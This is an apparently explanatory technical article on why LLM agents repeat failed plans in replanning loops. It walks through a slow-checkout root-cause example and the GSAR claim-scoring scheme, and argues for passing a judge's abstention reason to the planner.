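# Replanning loops in LLM agents and the use of a judge's abstention to revise the plan

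## Plans, judges and repeated failure

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, calls a tool such as a web search or a database query, reads the result and chooses again. For longer tasks, developers often divide the work among several components. A planner, usually a language model, writes a list of steps and revises it when something goes wrong. Tools carry out the steps and return evidence. A judge, which some authors call a verifier, then checks the plan or the result. It may be another language model, a suite of software tests or a few lines of code. When the check fails, the agent tries again, and some agents keep producing effectively the same plan until money or time runs out. How to end such a loop depends partly on what the judge reports, and the hardest case is when the judge abstains, meaning it gives no verdict.

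Loops of acting, checking and revising took their present form in three papers of 2022 and 2023. In *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a model alternated written reasoning with Wikipedia lookups, but it sometimes repeated earlier thoughts and actions without finding a way out. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model drafted, criticised and rewrote its own output for up to four rounds. Most of the gain came in the early rounds, and there was almost none on mathematics because one of the models answered "everything looks good" to 94% of its own solutions. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added a separate evaluator and had the agent write down a lesson after each failure and read it before the next attempt.

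### A slow checkout page

Suppose the checkout page of an online shop, which normally loads in a fifth of a second, starts to take four seconds. An alert starts an agent that does root cause analysis, the search for the fault behind a visible failure. Its planner writes four steps: read the processor and memory figures of the checkout servers, search the checkout service's log for errors, search the payment service's log, and write a report. The servers turn out to be half idle, the checkout log shows requests waiting for the database, and the payment log shows nothing unusual. The agent reports that a slow database query is holding up the checkout.

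The judge compares the report with the evidence and finds the main claim unsupported. Requests did wait for the database, but a congested network between the two machines would cause the same wait. The database's slow-query log, which lists every query that runs longer than a set limit, would settle the question, but no step in the plan collected it.

The example simplifies a system from *GSAR* (Kamelhar, 2026), in which a coordinating agent sends out specialists for computing, databases, storage and networks and merges their findings into one report. Kamelhar sees the main danger in the merging, because the report mixes observations from tools with inferences by the model, and an engineer who reads it cannot tell which are which. For example, "requests waited for the database" is an observation, while "a slow query caused the wait" is an inference that may well be right.

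### Rejection and abstention

A judge rejects work that it finds wrong or unsupported, and abstains when it cannot rule on what it received, ideally giving a reason. If the report had blamed overloaded servers, the judge could have rejected it because the processor figures contradict that claim. For the claim about the slow query, the judge could abstain and explain that the slow-query log is missing. The planner should look for another cause after the rejection, but after the abstention it should fetch the log, which may show that the cause it already has is correct.

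The line between rejecting a claim and abstaining on it is partly a design choice. A judge could reject the claim about the slow query because it is unsupported, or abstain because the evidence cannot settle it. FEVER, a public fact-checking benchmark, labels such claims "not enough info", separate from "supported" and "refuted". Kamelhar classes them as "ungrounded", which lowers the report's score, and keeps abstention as a separate signal for input that is malformed or too thin to judge. When a log is missing, the planner may therefore receive a low score in one system and an abstention with a reason in another.

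Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, made a similar distinction after the fact. They gave a second agent the correct answer to each case and had it trace a path from the evidence to that answer. They labelled the first agent's failure a "reasoning gap" if the signal was present in the data, and "data ambiguity" if no available source contained it. In 69 of the 70 cases they audited, the faulty component showed abnormal readings. That is an upper bound on how often the evidence would have been sufficient, because an agent that knows the answer can find a path that nobody could have picked out beforehand. Even so, the result is a reason not to attribute every failed diagnosis to missing data.

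*The Abstention Protocol* (2026) describes CoreSec, a system that finds faults in data-centre networks and withholds a diagnosis when its evidence is inadequate. CoreSec investigates the faults itself, with no separate judge. Roughly 60% of its abstentions come from gaps in the incoming measurements, and roughly 39% from conflicting signals. An abstention can therefore mean that a record is missing or that the records disagree, and fetching another log is an obvious remedy only when a record is missing. CoreSec's summary lists the sources that lacked fresh data and when they were last updated, which gives the human operator somewhere to start.

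An agent can also mistake missing data for a finding. Suppose the plan had included the slow-query log and the request had timed out. An agent that reads the empty reply as "no slow queries" would rule out the database without evidence. *Diviner* (2026) argues that in root cause analysis generally, a timeout, a refused permission, a partial response or a search over the wrong hours does not show that a symptom is absent. It concludes that root cause analysis agents need explicit states for failure and abstention.

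### Retry, regenerate, replan

An agent whose work fails the check can respond in several ways, which differ considerably in the resources they use and the problems they can fix.

| Response | What the agent does | What can change | In the checkout case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | Runs the same step or plan again | Only what chance or the passage of time changes | Sends a query that timed out once more |
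| Regenerate | Rewrites the report from the evidence it already has, with no new tool calls | Wording and conclusions | Withdraws the claim about a slow query |
| Replan | Changes the plan and gathers evidence again | Plan, evidence and conclusions | Adds the slow-query log to the list |

A retry helps when bad luck or bad timing caused the failure. In experiments by Shinn and colleagues, an agent that started afresh after each failure in a text game about household chores kept solving more tasks until about the sixth or seventh trial. But on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, plain retries solved none of the questions the agent had missed the first time, even though the model's settings allowed random variation.

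Regenerating a report in Kamelhar's system takes one additional call to a language model before the judge reviews it again. Replanning typically costs ten to a hundred times as much because specialists must go back to their tools. Kamelhar reports that the dominant failure in production logs is a loosely written summary of sound evidence, but gives no counts. If that holds elsewhere, many failed reports need no new investigation. But a rewrite cannot supply a missing log. In the checkout case, the rewritten report would contain only the finding that requests are waiting for the database. The judge could pass it because it is accurate, but the engineer on duty would still not know what to fix.

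Replanning is the response that can add the slow-query log to the investigation, on the condition that the new plan asks for it.

### When a new plan changes nothing

Suppose it does not. The second plan searches the payment log before the checkout log. The third puts the checkout log first again and moves the processor figures to the end. The fourth starts with the payment log, followed by the processor figures and then the checkout log. Each time, the tools run, the agent writes a report, and the judge raises the same objection. The planner has now reordered the same queries three times without retrieving the log on the database server that would decide the question.

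This is a degenerate replanning loop, in which the agent keeps replanning without changing whatever made the check fail, even if the plans look different. All four plans here are worded differently, so a program that compared them word for word would find no repetition.

A judge may keep rejecting plans because it demands something no plan can provide, rather than because evidence is missing. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) reports a small pilot in which a language model judged plans for answering multi-step questions. The model rejected all five plans it saw, repeatedly objecting that the plan did not guarantee that one thing was the same as another. No revision could have met this objection, because no plan can guarantee what a search will return. In ten runs of the same pilot without verification or a step limit, the agent called the same tool until the company serving the model refused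 further requests. With five questions and one small model, the pilot is too small to estimate how often either failure occurs, but it shows that both happen.

In a larger study, *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) ran 48,000 simulated diagnoses of cloud failures and had GPT-5 label the reasoning errors in about 3,000 of them. When GPT-5 found repeated planning or reasoning without substantive progress, the agent was at least 45% less likely to name the right location or type of fault. The association was stronger for agents that wrote a plan and adjusted it after each step than for agents that chose one action at a time. The researchers suggest that the replanning step may be associated with stalls persisting rather than resolving. Hard cases could produce both the stalling and the wrong answers, so the correlation does not show that one causes the other.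 The study also used open models of 3 to 104 billion parameters, which were much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

Replanning repeatedly is useful when each round changes the evidence or the approach. If the second checkout plan adds the slow-query log, the log will either show a slow query at the right minute or make the database a less likely cause and the network a more likely one. The judge may well raise a different objection to the new plan.

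In an example from Shinn and colleagues, an agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug, went to the wrong desk and twice tried to switch on a lamp that was not there. After failing, it wrote down which desk held the lamp, and on the second attempt it went there first and succeeded. With such notes the agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks over repeated trials. On a simulated shopping site, the researchers stopped using the same method after four trials because the agent was not improving and its notes did not help. Writing down a lesson therefore does not by itself give an agent a new approach. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) reports a related failure in root cause analysis, where some agents establish that a service's connections are normal but do not move on to the routing or configuration checks that this result makes more urgent.

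Counting repetitions gives a rough test at best. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) treats three repeats of the same action as beyond ordinary human trial and error, and examines whether agents change course at that point and again after six. That seems about right for an agent clicking a dead link, but in an investigation an identical query can be worth sending again because measurements arrive late. CoreSec often abstains early in an incident, when evidence is sparse. A count of identical plans would also miss the four checkout plans. A better test is whether what the judge objected to has changed, or could have changed, since the last round.

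### Three answers and what divides them

In April 2026, Kamelhar proposed including the judge's reason for abstaining in the planner's prompt for a new plan, instead of retrying the old one. Kamelhar calls this the most effective remedy observed for degenerate loops but publishes no measurement of its effect.

Developers can respond to repeated failure in three ways. They can tell the planner why the judge abstained, set a retry budget (a fixed limit on further attempts), or have the agent stop when another repair would probably do harm. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) describes how a judge can wrongly fail a valid plan, the repair can break it, and the judge can then pass the broken version. A developer could combine all three approaches, but their advocates disagree about whether a stated reason really changes the next plan, what an abstention reveals about the plan, the evidence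 or the judge, and whether an agent that gives up should deliver its unfinished result with a warning.

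## Why an agent repeats a plan that has failed

The checkout agent kept failing because none of its four plans fetched the slow-query log. A loop may continue because of the information that reaches the planner, the record of earlier attempts in its prompt, the evidence its tools can reach, the check the judge applies, or the actions available to the agent. Allowing more attempts may not fix the cause.

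### How often agents loop

Repeated steps are common even in successful runs. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) labelled the failures in 310 runs of an agent that investigates faults in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. With Kimi-K2, over 90% of the successful runs contained repeated steps. Gemini-3-Flash repeated steps less in its failed runs, and the researchers suspect that it sometimes fails because it does not iterate enough.

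*LAMB* (2026) offers a stricter test, under which an action is redundant if the agent could have known beforehand that it would reveal nothing new, change nothing that matters to the task and satisfy no precondition of a later step. Rewording a query to get facts the agent already has is redundant under this test, but repeating a query after fixing the permission that blocked it is not.

Researchers have counted loops in several ways. Duan, Shieh and colleagues (*A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*) studied agents that work through a command line. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, 2026) gave agents 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the opening hours of a shop's nearest branch. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, 2025) examined failed runs that another team had annotated, looking for agents that repeated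 earlier mistakes until the run collapsed.

| Study | Agents | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | Command line, two open models | Identical or equivalent actions without progress | Loop rates of 26.7% (Klear-8B-SFT) and 13.7% (Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B) |
| Aghzal and colleagues | Websites, GPT-5-nano | The same action more than three times | 10.4% of failures |
| Aghzal and colleagues | Websites, GPT-5-nano | Valid actions that left the page unchanged | 34.2% of actions |
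| Sinha and colleagues | General questions, household tasks, online shopping | Earlier mistakes repeated until the run failed | Roughly 20%, 48% and 33% of failures |

These rates have different denominators, so they can't be combined into a single figure for how often agents loop. The last row is a rough estimate, because judging whether a step was right is partly subjective in such tasks. The command-line and web figures come from small models.

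### The planner learns nothing new

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of its prompt. If the second prompt repeats the first and adds only the word "failed", a plan that uses the slow-query log is only slightly more likely than before, and the most likely plan is close to the one that just failed. If developers set the model to pick the most likely word every time, an unchanged prompt normally produces the identical plan. While preparing an experiment, Verma (2026, *Try Again, Don't Look Back*) found that a model with this setting returned a byte-for-byte identical program on every retry.

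Some randomness in a model's output does not help much when the model lacks the right plan. In *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 102 block-stacking puzzles, allowing three minutes for each. When a plan was invalid, their program discarded it and sent the original prompt again without mentioning the failure. The model solved 65 puzzles in a median of two attempts and failed the other 37 after a median of 15. Most of its successful plans were shorter than those of a conventional planner built to shorten its solutions, and the researchers suspect that the model recalls solutions from its training data rather than searching for them. If so, further attempts are unlikely to produce a valid plan when the first few have not.

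More feedback helps little if it doesn't show whether the agent is getting closer to its goal. In a second setup, Haiku moved one block at a time in a simulator, which reported the blocks' new position and whether the move was legal, but not whether it brought the goal closer. The model solved 68 puzzles instead of 65, and used 5.7 times as many tokens (the word fragments models read and write) per solution.

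How much a failure message reveals seems to affect whether a model can repair the error. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) fed error messages back to seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, on two sets of short Python exercises. The models repaired about 77% of the errors in which a program used an undefined name, but only about 45% of those in which it ran and gave a wrong answer. A message about an undefined name nearly contains the repair, whereas a failed test shows that the logic is wrong without showing where. Logic errors are also harder to repair in themselves, so the message can explain only part of the difference. A judge that returns only "unsupported" leaves the planner in much the same position as a failed test does.

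Verma tested directly whether a more detailed failure message helps, using 378 Python exercises and Qwen2.5-Coder models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. After a failure, the model saw its failed program with either a bare notice that it was wrong or a notice that also gave the input that broke it, the expected result and the actual one. Over eight repair attempts, the extra detail raised the share of solved exercises by 0, 2.6 and 0.8 percentage points respectively, differences that could be due to chance. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) reports a similar result for programs that control robots. Across 252 initial failures, feedback on the actual failure worked about as well as feedback from a different episode or one fixed text per task, although all three worked better than simply trying again. Both experiments used small models, which may fail to use information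 that a larger model would.

The planner may also repeat a plan because it fails to come up with a new one. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, asked five models to find the best candidate using a fixed number of noisy, simulated laboratory measurements. Three of the models used most of their measurements on candidates they had already tested. Listing the untried candidates in the prompt reduced this repetition, and on real protein data it led two of the models to much better final choices. The equivalent in the checkout case would be a list of the logs the agent has not opened.

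### The failed attempt becomes an example to follow

Agents usually keep earlier attempts in the prompt so that the planner can learn from them, but the planner may also imitate them. In Verma's experiment, models that saw their failed program returned a nearly identical one in 33–68% of retries, compared with 2–14% when they received only the original question. When the models saw the failed program with only a notice that it had failed, the smallest scored 6.1 percentage points lower than when it was just asked again, and the middle one scored 6.9 points lower. The largest scored 1.9 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

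Adding solved examples from other exercises made no measurable difference, so prompt length does not explain the loss. Across six set-ups with two model families, the loss was larger when the model's first attempts were worse. That makes sense, since staying close to a nearly correct program does little harm. Asking the model to explain the fault before rewriting cut near-identical retries by roughly a third, but used considerably more tokens.

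Past mistakes can lead a model to make new ones as well as repeat old ones. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived, a task that needs no planning. The researchers then rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The model was less accurate at turn 100 when that share was larger, even though a step counted as correct if the model added properly to the previous total, whether or not that total was right.

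A model is more likely to make a mistake when its context contains its own earlier mistakes, an effect that *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* calls self-conditioning. The paper's explanation is that models learn in training to produce the likeliest continuation of a text, and after a string of mistakes another mistake is a likely continuation. Very large models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, showed the effect too. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their training rewards correct results, or because their context at each turn leaves out their earlier reasoning.

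Duan and colleagues found that in runs that ended in a loop, the entropy of the model's next action drifted away from its normal level tens to hundreds of turns before the first repetition. Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread across the possible actions. For actions with probabilities pᵢ, it is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is high when several actions are about equally likely and zero when one is certain.

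The researchers tried raising the model's temperature, a setting that gives less likely words a better chance. This lowered the loop rate from 26.7% to 22.9% for Klear and from 13.7% to 8.2% for Qwen3-Coder. They also tried replacing the history with a summary, which lowered the original rates to 24.5% and 9.6% and reduced the accuracy of strong models less than raising the temperature did. Most loops remained with either remedy, so a cluttered history is probably only one of several causes.

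Clearing the conversation tests more directly whether the history does harm. In *The Debugging Decay Index*, Adnan and Kuhn (2025) followed 18 models as they repaired Python programs, and modelled their effectiveness as decaying exponentially over successive attempts. Most models lost 60–80% of their effectiveness within two or three attempts. Some decline is inevitable, because the easy faults are fixed first. But Adnan and Kuhn also cleared the conversation partway through for nine models, while keeping the total at six attempts. Seven of the nine solved more exercises with either of the two restart points tested. With the better one, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 72.6% to 82.3%. The exercises and the number of attempts were the same, so the old conversation probably contributed to the earlier failures.

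An agent in the middle of an investigation cannot simply forget everything, since its history also holds the evidence it has collected.

### The missing evidence stays missing

In the pilot by Afoud and Wu, each question came with twenty paragraphs, about four of which supported the answer. On average, the agent found 67% of the paragraphs it needed, and it found all of them in only a quarter of the runs. Its search tool matched individual words, but the agent sent it whole sentences. Better queries might have found the missing paragraphs, but they would not help an agent that needs a log nobody recorded.

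Agents often fail to seek out evidence that is within reach. In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on grid maps that revealed only the squares the agent had visited and the directions open from each. The agent had to find several locations on the map and visit them in a permitted order. The locations were named with meaningless codes, so general knowledge did not help.

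To separate searching from wandering, the researchers examined the agent's path since it last made progress, meaning that it entered a new square or completed a step that was ready. A move was an error if it brought the agent no closer to any useful square. Where several squares were worth reaching, a move was also an error if it raised the path's staleness score:

S = c + e + n, with c = |E| − |V| + 1

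V is the set of squares on the path and E is the set of connections the agent used between them, so c counts closed circuits. A straight walk through four squares uses three connections and gives c = 0, while a walk around a block of four squares uses four connections and gives c = 1. e counts each use of a connection beyond the second, and n counts each visit to a square beyond the second, so an agent can retrace its steps once without penalty.

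Models that made more errors when they needed to explore succeeded less often. The logarithm of the exploration error accounted for about 95% of the variation in success between models, while errors in using what the agent had found accounted for almost none. This follows partly from the task's design, because an agent cannot visit a location it has not found. The effect of helping the agents is more informative. A structured list of the squares seen, the squares unseen and the state of each step raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 63.0% to 92.6% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's from 51.9% to 88.9%. Even one sentence telling GPT-4.1 to put exploration first raised its success rate to 80%. Listing what remains unexamined seems to reduce the repetition that a history of failed attempts may encourage.

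Other experiments show agents settling early on a promising lead. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), a Qwen2.5-7B model searching for the highest point of a hidden landscape often settled on a lower peak and spent most of its remaining queries nearby. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents chose between two helpers of unequal quality over 50 rounds. They settled on one within the first few rounds, often the worse one, and did not reconsider. An agent that behaves this way would keep returning to the checkout log, where it found its first clue.

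Training can strengthen an agent's habit of repeating a failed plan. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) measured what share of the important places, objects and states a model discovered when it could explore simulated environments freely. Qwen3-4B found 28.5% before further training to complete tasks and 18.8% after.

### The check itself is wrong

If the judge's check is faulty, a better plan may be no more likely to pass. In Afoud and Wu's pilot, the judge was the same 8-billion-parameter model as the planner, and it required guarantees that no plan could give. After the planner revised its plan, the judge repeated one objection word for word. The system then dropped the plan and treated the question as a single task.

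This happened to do no harm. Among the runs with checks, one of the 12 that carried out a plan ended in a correct answer, compared with 12 of the 15 that did not. Four subtasks typically shared a budget of 12 steps, which left the agent no steps to rephrase a failed search, and an error in an early subtask spoiled the later ones. The judge had good reason to doubt the plans, but the objection it actually raised contained nothing the planner could use to revise them.

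Checks written in code can also go wrong. Verma discovered, before any result depended on it, that the test program was stripping the indentation from the models' answers. Because Python uses indentation to mark a program's structure, correct programs could have failed however often the models rewrote them. Gemini 2.5 Pro first scored 73.2% on one set of exercises, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 86.6%. Arimbur attributes Pro's low score partly to reasoning text that interfered with the code for extracting its answer. A developer who sees only the failures could easily conclude that the model cannot fix its program.

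In the Kubernetes runs, faulty checking more often meant that agents declared success without confirming it. Sebin and colleagues report a 52% increase in this fault in Gemini-3-Flash's failed runs compared with its successful ones. An agent that accepts its own bad work stops too early, before it can start looping.

### The agent has no way to decline

At each step, an agent chooses from the actions its developer has provided. If none of them lets it report that it cannot proceed or that the page is not what the plan assumed, a stuck agent must choose another action, and it often repeats what it did before.

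Aghzal and colleagues compared three sets of actions. When GPT-5-nano could name any action and target, 34% of its choices were invalid. A numbered list of valid actions cut this to 2%, but an uncertain agent then chose more or less arbitrarily. With broader commands, such as searching the web or opening an address, a stuck agent tended to use those, and 32% of the addresses it opened led nowhere. They recommend giving agents an explicit way to signal uncertainty or request a new plan.

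Their own agents had one round of replanning, in which the model first decided whether its existing plan was still usable. Replanning raised the success rate substantially, even though the new plans resembled those of human experts less than the original plans did. By then the agent had explored the site, so the planner had new information to use.

In Afoud and Wu's pilot, the agents without checks could submit an answer with a "finish" action but could not decline to give one. They never used "finish" in ten runs with a limit of 12 steps. The agents with checks ended every run with an answer or a recorded reason for stopping. Afoud and Wu caution that the checks may account for little of this difference, because these agents also had a guard against identical repeated calls.

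An agent that can give up sometimes does so on problems it could solve. In the simulator, Haiku declared six puzzles unsolvable and stopped, although it had solved four of them when it wrote out whole plans. Sebin and colleagues found that Kimi-K2 often quit just before solving a problem or continued indefinitely. At least in these models, an agent's own judgment that it is stuck is therefore unreliable.

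### Fixing one check breaks another

An agent can also alternate between two plans, each of which repairs what the other breaks. Afoud and Wu imagine a program that loses the time zone when it stores a time. An agent corrects the stored format, and the test for that fault passes, but three other tests that expect the old format now fail. If the planner then sees only those three failures, the obvious repair is to restore the old format, which brings back the original fault.

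The same could happen to the checkout report. A judge might fail it for leaving out the network when it names the database as the cause, and then for leaving out the database when it names the network.

Nobody seems to have measured how often agents alternate in this way yet. Park and colleagues had to allow for a similar pattern on their maps. An agent between two unexplored squares can step back and forth forever, because each step takes it closer to one of them. They scored the whole path because each move looks like progress on its own. Afoud and Wu propose sending the failure back to the part of the plan that defines the format for both the storing and the reading code, so that the agent has to satisfy all four tests together.

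### The same query 254 times

Several of these causes occurred together in an agent that the company Funnel uses internally to answer questions about business data. *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (Catovic, 2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned each new task to Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. GLM averaged 7.8 seconds per call, compared with 18.1 for Opus, but it took 14% longer overall because it made 19 tool calls per task, compared with 11 for Opus. GLM executed a single database query 113 times in one run and 254 times in another.

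In one of those runs, the tool showed only a 20-row preview, and the model kept repeating the query to get the rest. Every call succeeded, so the model received no error message and its history filled with calls that appeared to have worked. Catovic does not explain the other run.

The tools and instructions were partly at fault. Some saved instructions named tables and fields that did not exist, some tools had ambiguous descriptions, and nothing blocked repeated calls. Yet Opus overcame most of these problems under the same conditions. Catovic says GLM-5.2 later worked well but gives no loop counts from after the repairs, so the case does not show how much of the difference better tools would remove.

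Stronger models also stop repeating failed plans more easily in other experiments. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all of Park and colleagues' maps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, already an old model by late 2026, solved every exercise in Adnan and Kuhn's experiment within about two attempts. But better support can make up much of the difference between models. GPT-4.1 came within eight percentage points of a perfect score once it had a list of what it had and had not seen.

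Some models that stop looping fail in other ways, which can be harder to notice because calls don't pile up as they do in a loop. In a few exploratory runs by Afoud and Wu with Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B, the agents without checks no longer kept running until something stopped them, but on harder questions they settled on a plausible but wrong person or place and gave a fluent wrong answer. These observations were informal, but they fit what Sebin and colleagues found. Gemini-3-Flash was by far the best of their three models at identifying faults, and its typical failure was to accept a diagnosis without verifying it.

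A more capable model may also recognise a missing record or an impossible demand sooner, but only if its input distinguishes these from an ordinary mistake in the plan.

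## The case for telling the planner why the judge abstained

A judge that has compared a report with its evidence can often tell whether a record is missing or the reasoning is faulty. Kamelhar proposes passing the judge's reason for abstaining to the planner. The proposal is part of GSAR (Grounding-Stratified Adaptive Replanning), which scores a report claim by claim and uses the score to decide whether to release the report, rewrite it or investigate again. The score determines whether the planner receives the reason, but the case for passing it on does not depend on how GSAR calculates the score.

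### How GSAR classifies claims

In GSAR the judge checks only the merged report, because a specialist mostly returns tool readings, which the evidence supports almost by definition. Using all the raw evidence, the judge splits the report into claims that each assert one thing and sorts them into four classes. A claim is grounded if the evidence supports it, ungrounded if nothing supports it, and contradicted if the evidence conflicts with it. A complementary claim offers a valid alternative that neither repeats a grounded claim nor conflicts with any grounded or contradicted one. In the checkout report, "a slow network could also cause the wait" would be complementary.

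The judge also labels each claim with the kind of evidence behind it. Each kind has a weight between 0 and 1, and by default tool observations have a higher weight than the model's inferences.

| Kind of evidence | Default weight | Example from the checkout case |
|---|---|---|
| Direct match with a tool's output | 1.00 | The log shows requests waiting for the database |
| Specific figure from a step's output | 0.95 | The processors were 52% busy |
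| The original alert | 0.90 | The page takes four seconds to load |
| Complementary finding | 0.85 | A slow network could also cause the wait |
| Combination of several specialists' findings | 0.80 | The checkout servers and the payment service were both healthy |
| Absence of a signal | 0.70 | The payment log shows nothing unusual |
| The model's own inference | 0.60 | A slow query caused the wait |
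| General knowledge | 0.60 | Missing indexes often make queries slow |

Kamelhar presents these weights as expert judgement and expects each organisation to adjust them using 100 to 200 examples that people have graded.

### From claims to a decision

For any class of claims, W is the sum of the weights of the claims in it. With G for grounded, U for ungrounded, X for contradicted and K for complementary, the score is:

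S = (W(G) + W(K)) / (W(G) + W(U) + ρ·W(X) + W(K))

The factor ρ, 0.5 by default, sets how heavily contradicted claims count against the report. The score S runs from 0 to 1, and a report with no claims scores 0.5. The system releases a report that scores 0.80 or more, regenerates one that scores from 0.65 up to 0.80, and replans if the score is below 0.65.

Kamelhar works through a report with five claims about an overloaded server:

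| Claim | Class | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Processor use reached 97% at 14:02 | Grounded | 1.00 |
| The request rate dropped at the same time | Grounded | 0.95 |
| A runaway background job is the likely cause | Ungrounded | 0.60 |
| A region-wide network event is also plausible | Complementary | 0.85 |
| The overload was brief | Contradicted | 0.60 |

A log that shows the overload lasting until 14:17 contradicts the last claim. The score is:

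S = (1.95 + 0.85) / (1.95 + 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.85) = 2.80 / 3.70 ≈ 0.757

The system therefore rewrites the report. Kamelhar advises dropping or softening the two weak claims without rerunning any tools. A system that could only release or replan would have sent the specialists back to their tools, even though their evidence was largely sound.

### What the score leaves out

S measures how much of a report the evidence supports, but not whether it supports the claims that matter. Suppose the checkout report makes four claims. The servers were half idle (1.00), requests waited for the database (1.00) and the payment log showed nothing unusual (0.70). The fourth, that a slow query caused the wait, is an ungrounded inference (0.60). Then S = 2.70 / 3.30 ≈ 0.82, and the system releases the report even though its diagnosis has no support.

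Oracle's *GSAR Typed Grounding*, a notebook of runnable examples from Kamelhar's employer, scores a shorter report that contains one tool reading and one unsupported inference. That report's score is S = 1.00 / 1.60 = 0.625, which is low enough to trigger a replan. The inference has no more support in the checkout report, but two more observations, both true and routine, raise the score enough for that report to pass.

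The documentation of Kamelhar's code introduces GSAR with an example of a similar mistake. An agent cites three log lines, two measurements and an alert, all real. It then concludes that a configuration change caused an outage, although the evidence shows only that the change came thirty seconds before the outage. If the report states the six observations as separate claims, the default weights give a score of 5.90 / 6.50 ≈ 0.91. GSAR would therefore release the report, even though the documentation uses this example to show why GSAR is needed.

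With ρ at 0.5, S also penalizes a claim that the evidence contradicts half as much as one that the evidence merely fails to support. If a log ruled out the runaway job in the five-claim report, that claim would move from ungrounded to contradicted, and S would rise from 0.757 to 2.80 / 3.40 ≈ 0.82. The system would then release a report that had needed rewriting, because one of its claims was proved false. Kamelhar caps ρ at 1, where both kinds of claim carry the same penalty. The formula does not need that cap, because S stays between 0 and 1 for any larger ρ as well.

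Kamelhar suggests that strictly regulated organisations lower the weights for inference and general knowledge towards zero, so that reports must rest on tool output. But the same weights set the penalty for unsupported claims. If inference has a weight of zero, the two weak claims in the five-claim example no longer count, and S = 2.80 / 2.80 = 1. That report passes with any inference weight below about 0.47.

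A separate rule would handle these cases better than new weights would. The system could refuse to release a report while its main conclusion is ungrounded or any of its claims is contradicted. The rule could use the judge's existing claim lists, and the judge would only have to mark which claim is the main conclusion.

### Why the planner should see the reason

A planner that sees only a low score cannot tell whether to look for a different cause, open another log or repeat a query that timed out. An abstention with a reason narrows the choice considerably. Kamelhar reads an abstention as a sign that the plan is "ill-posed for the evidence available", meaning that the report addresses a question that the plan's evidence cannot settle. The plan then has to change, because a retry or a rewrite cannot fix that problem, and the judge's reason describes what the change must achieve.

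The judge is also well placed to detect missing evidence, because it reads the evidence from all the specialists, while each specialist works in its own field. A database specialist that finds requests waiting may reasonably propose a query as the cause. Only a component that also looks for network measurements, and finds none, can determine that the evidence leaves both the query and the network as possible causes.

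Passing on the reason takes little extra compute, because the system has already run the judge and a sentence or two adds little to the planner's prompt. Another investigation takes much more. Suppose each new plan has the same chance p of collecting the missing evidence. The expected number of investigations until one succeeds is 1/p, so raising p from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts it from 5 to 2.5. If the planner never includes the slow-query log in a plan, p is zero and repeated attempts will not find the evidence.

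Systems that check agents against safety rules rarely use the result of the check to revise the plan. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found that all but one of the enforcement systems it covered respond to a violation by blocking the action, logging it and carrying on, or aborting the task. The exception, Agent-C, replaces only the tool call that broke the rule. None of the systems rewrites part of the plan so that it obeys the rules and still reaches the goal. The survey cites established methods for repairing plans, but these need plans in a formal notation, and language models write theirs in ordinary language. Evidence checks have the same problem, because a program cannot easily confirm that a revised plan written in prose covers the gap the judge named.

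GSAR's published experiments test the scoring, not this remedy. The argument for the remedy is plausible without experimental support, but it assumes that the judge correctly identifies what is missing and that the planner acts on it.

### One abstention, step by step

GSAR's judge fills in a fixed set of fields. The table shows what each field might contain if the judge abstained on the checkout report, and what Kamelhar's published algorithm does with it.

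| Field | Possible content | Use in the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Four lists of claims | Three grounded claims, one ungrounded | Computes S |
| The judge's own score | 0.55 | None (kept for audits) |
| Yes-or-no verdict | Not grounded | None |
| Gaps | No slow-query log from the database server | None |
| Contradictions | None found | None |
| Whether the report needs verification, and why | Yes, the cause of the wait is unconfirmed | None |
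| One-sentence explanation | The evidence does not show why the database answered slowly | Goes to the planner or the rewriter |
| Decision status | Abstain | Helps choose between rewriting and replanning |
| Abstain reason | A slow query and a slow network would both cause these waits, and the slow-query log would separate them | None |

The algorithm thus leaves out the step that Kamelhar recommends. Its plan-revision function receives the old plan, the report and the one-sentence explanation, but not the abstain reason or the gaps. An explanation like the one in the table would leave the planner to work out which record to fetch. Kamelhar's released code instead passes everything the judge produced to the developer's replanning function, along with the report and the evidence, but the developer has to supply the old plan separately.

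If the abstain reason does reach the planner, its prompt contains the four-step plan, the judge's remark about the slow-query log and an instruction to gather more evidence before anyone writes another report. A sensible new plan would keep the processor figures and the checkout log, which the agent already has, and leave the payment service alone. It would add one step to read the slow-query log for the minutes around the alert and another to measure how long a message takes to travel between the checkout server and the database, so only the database and network specialists would need to run.

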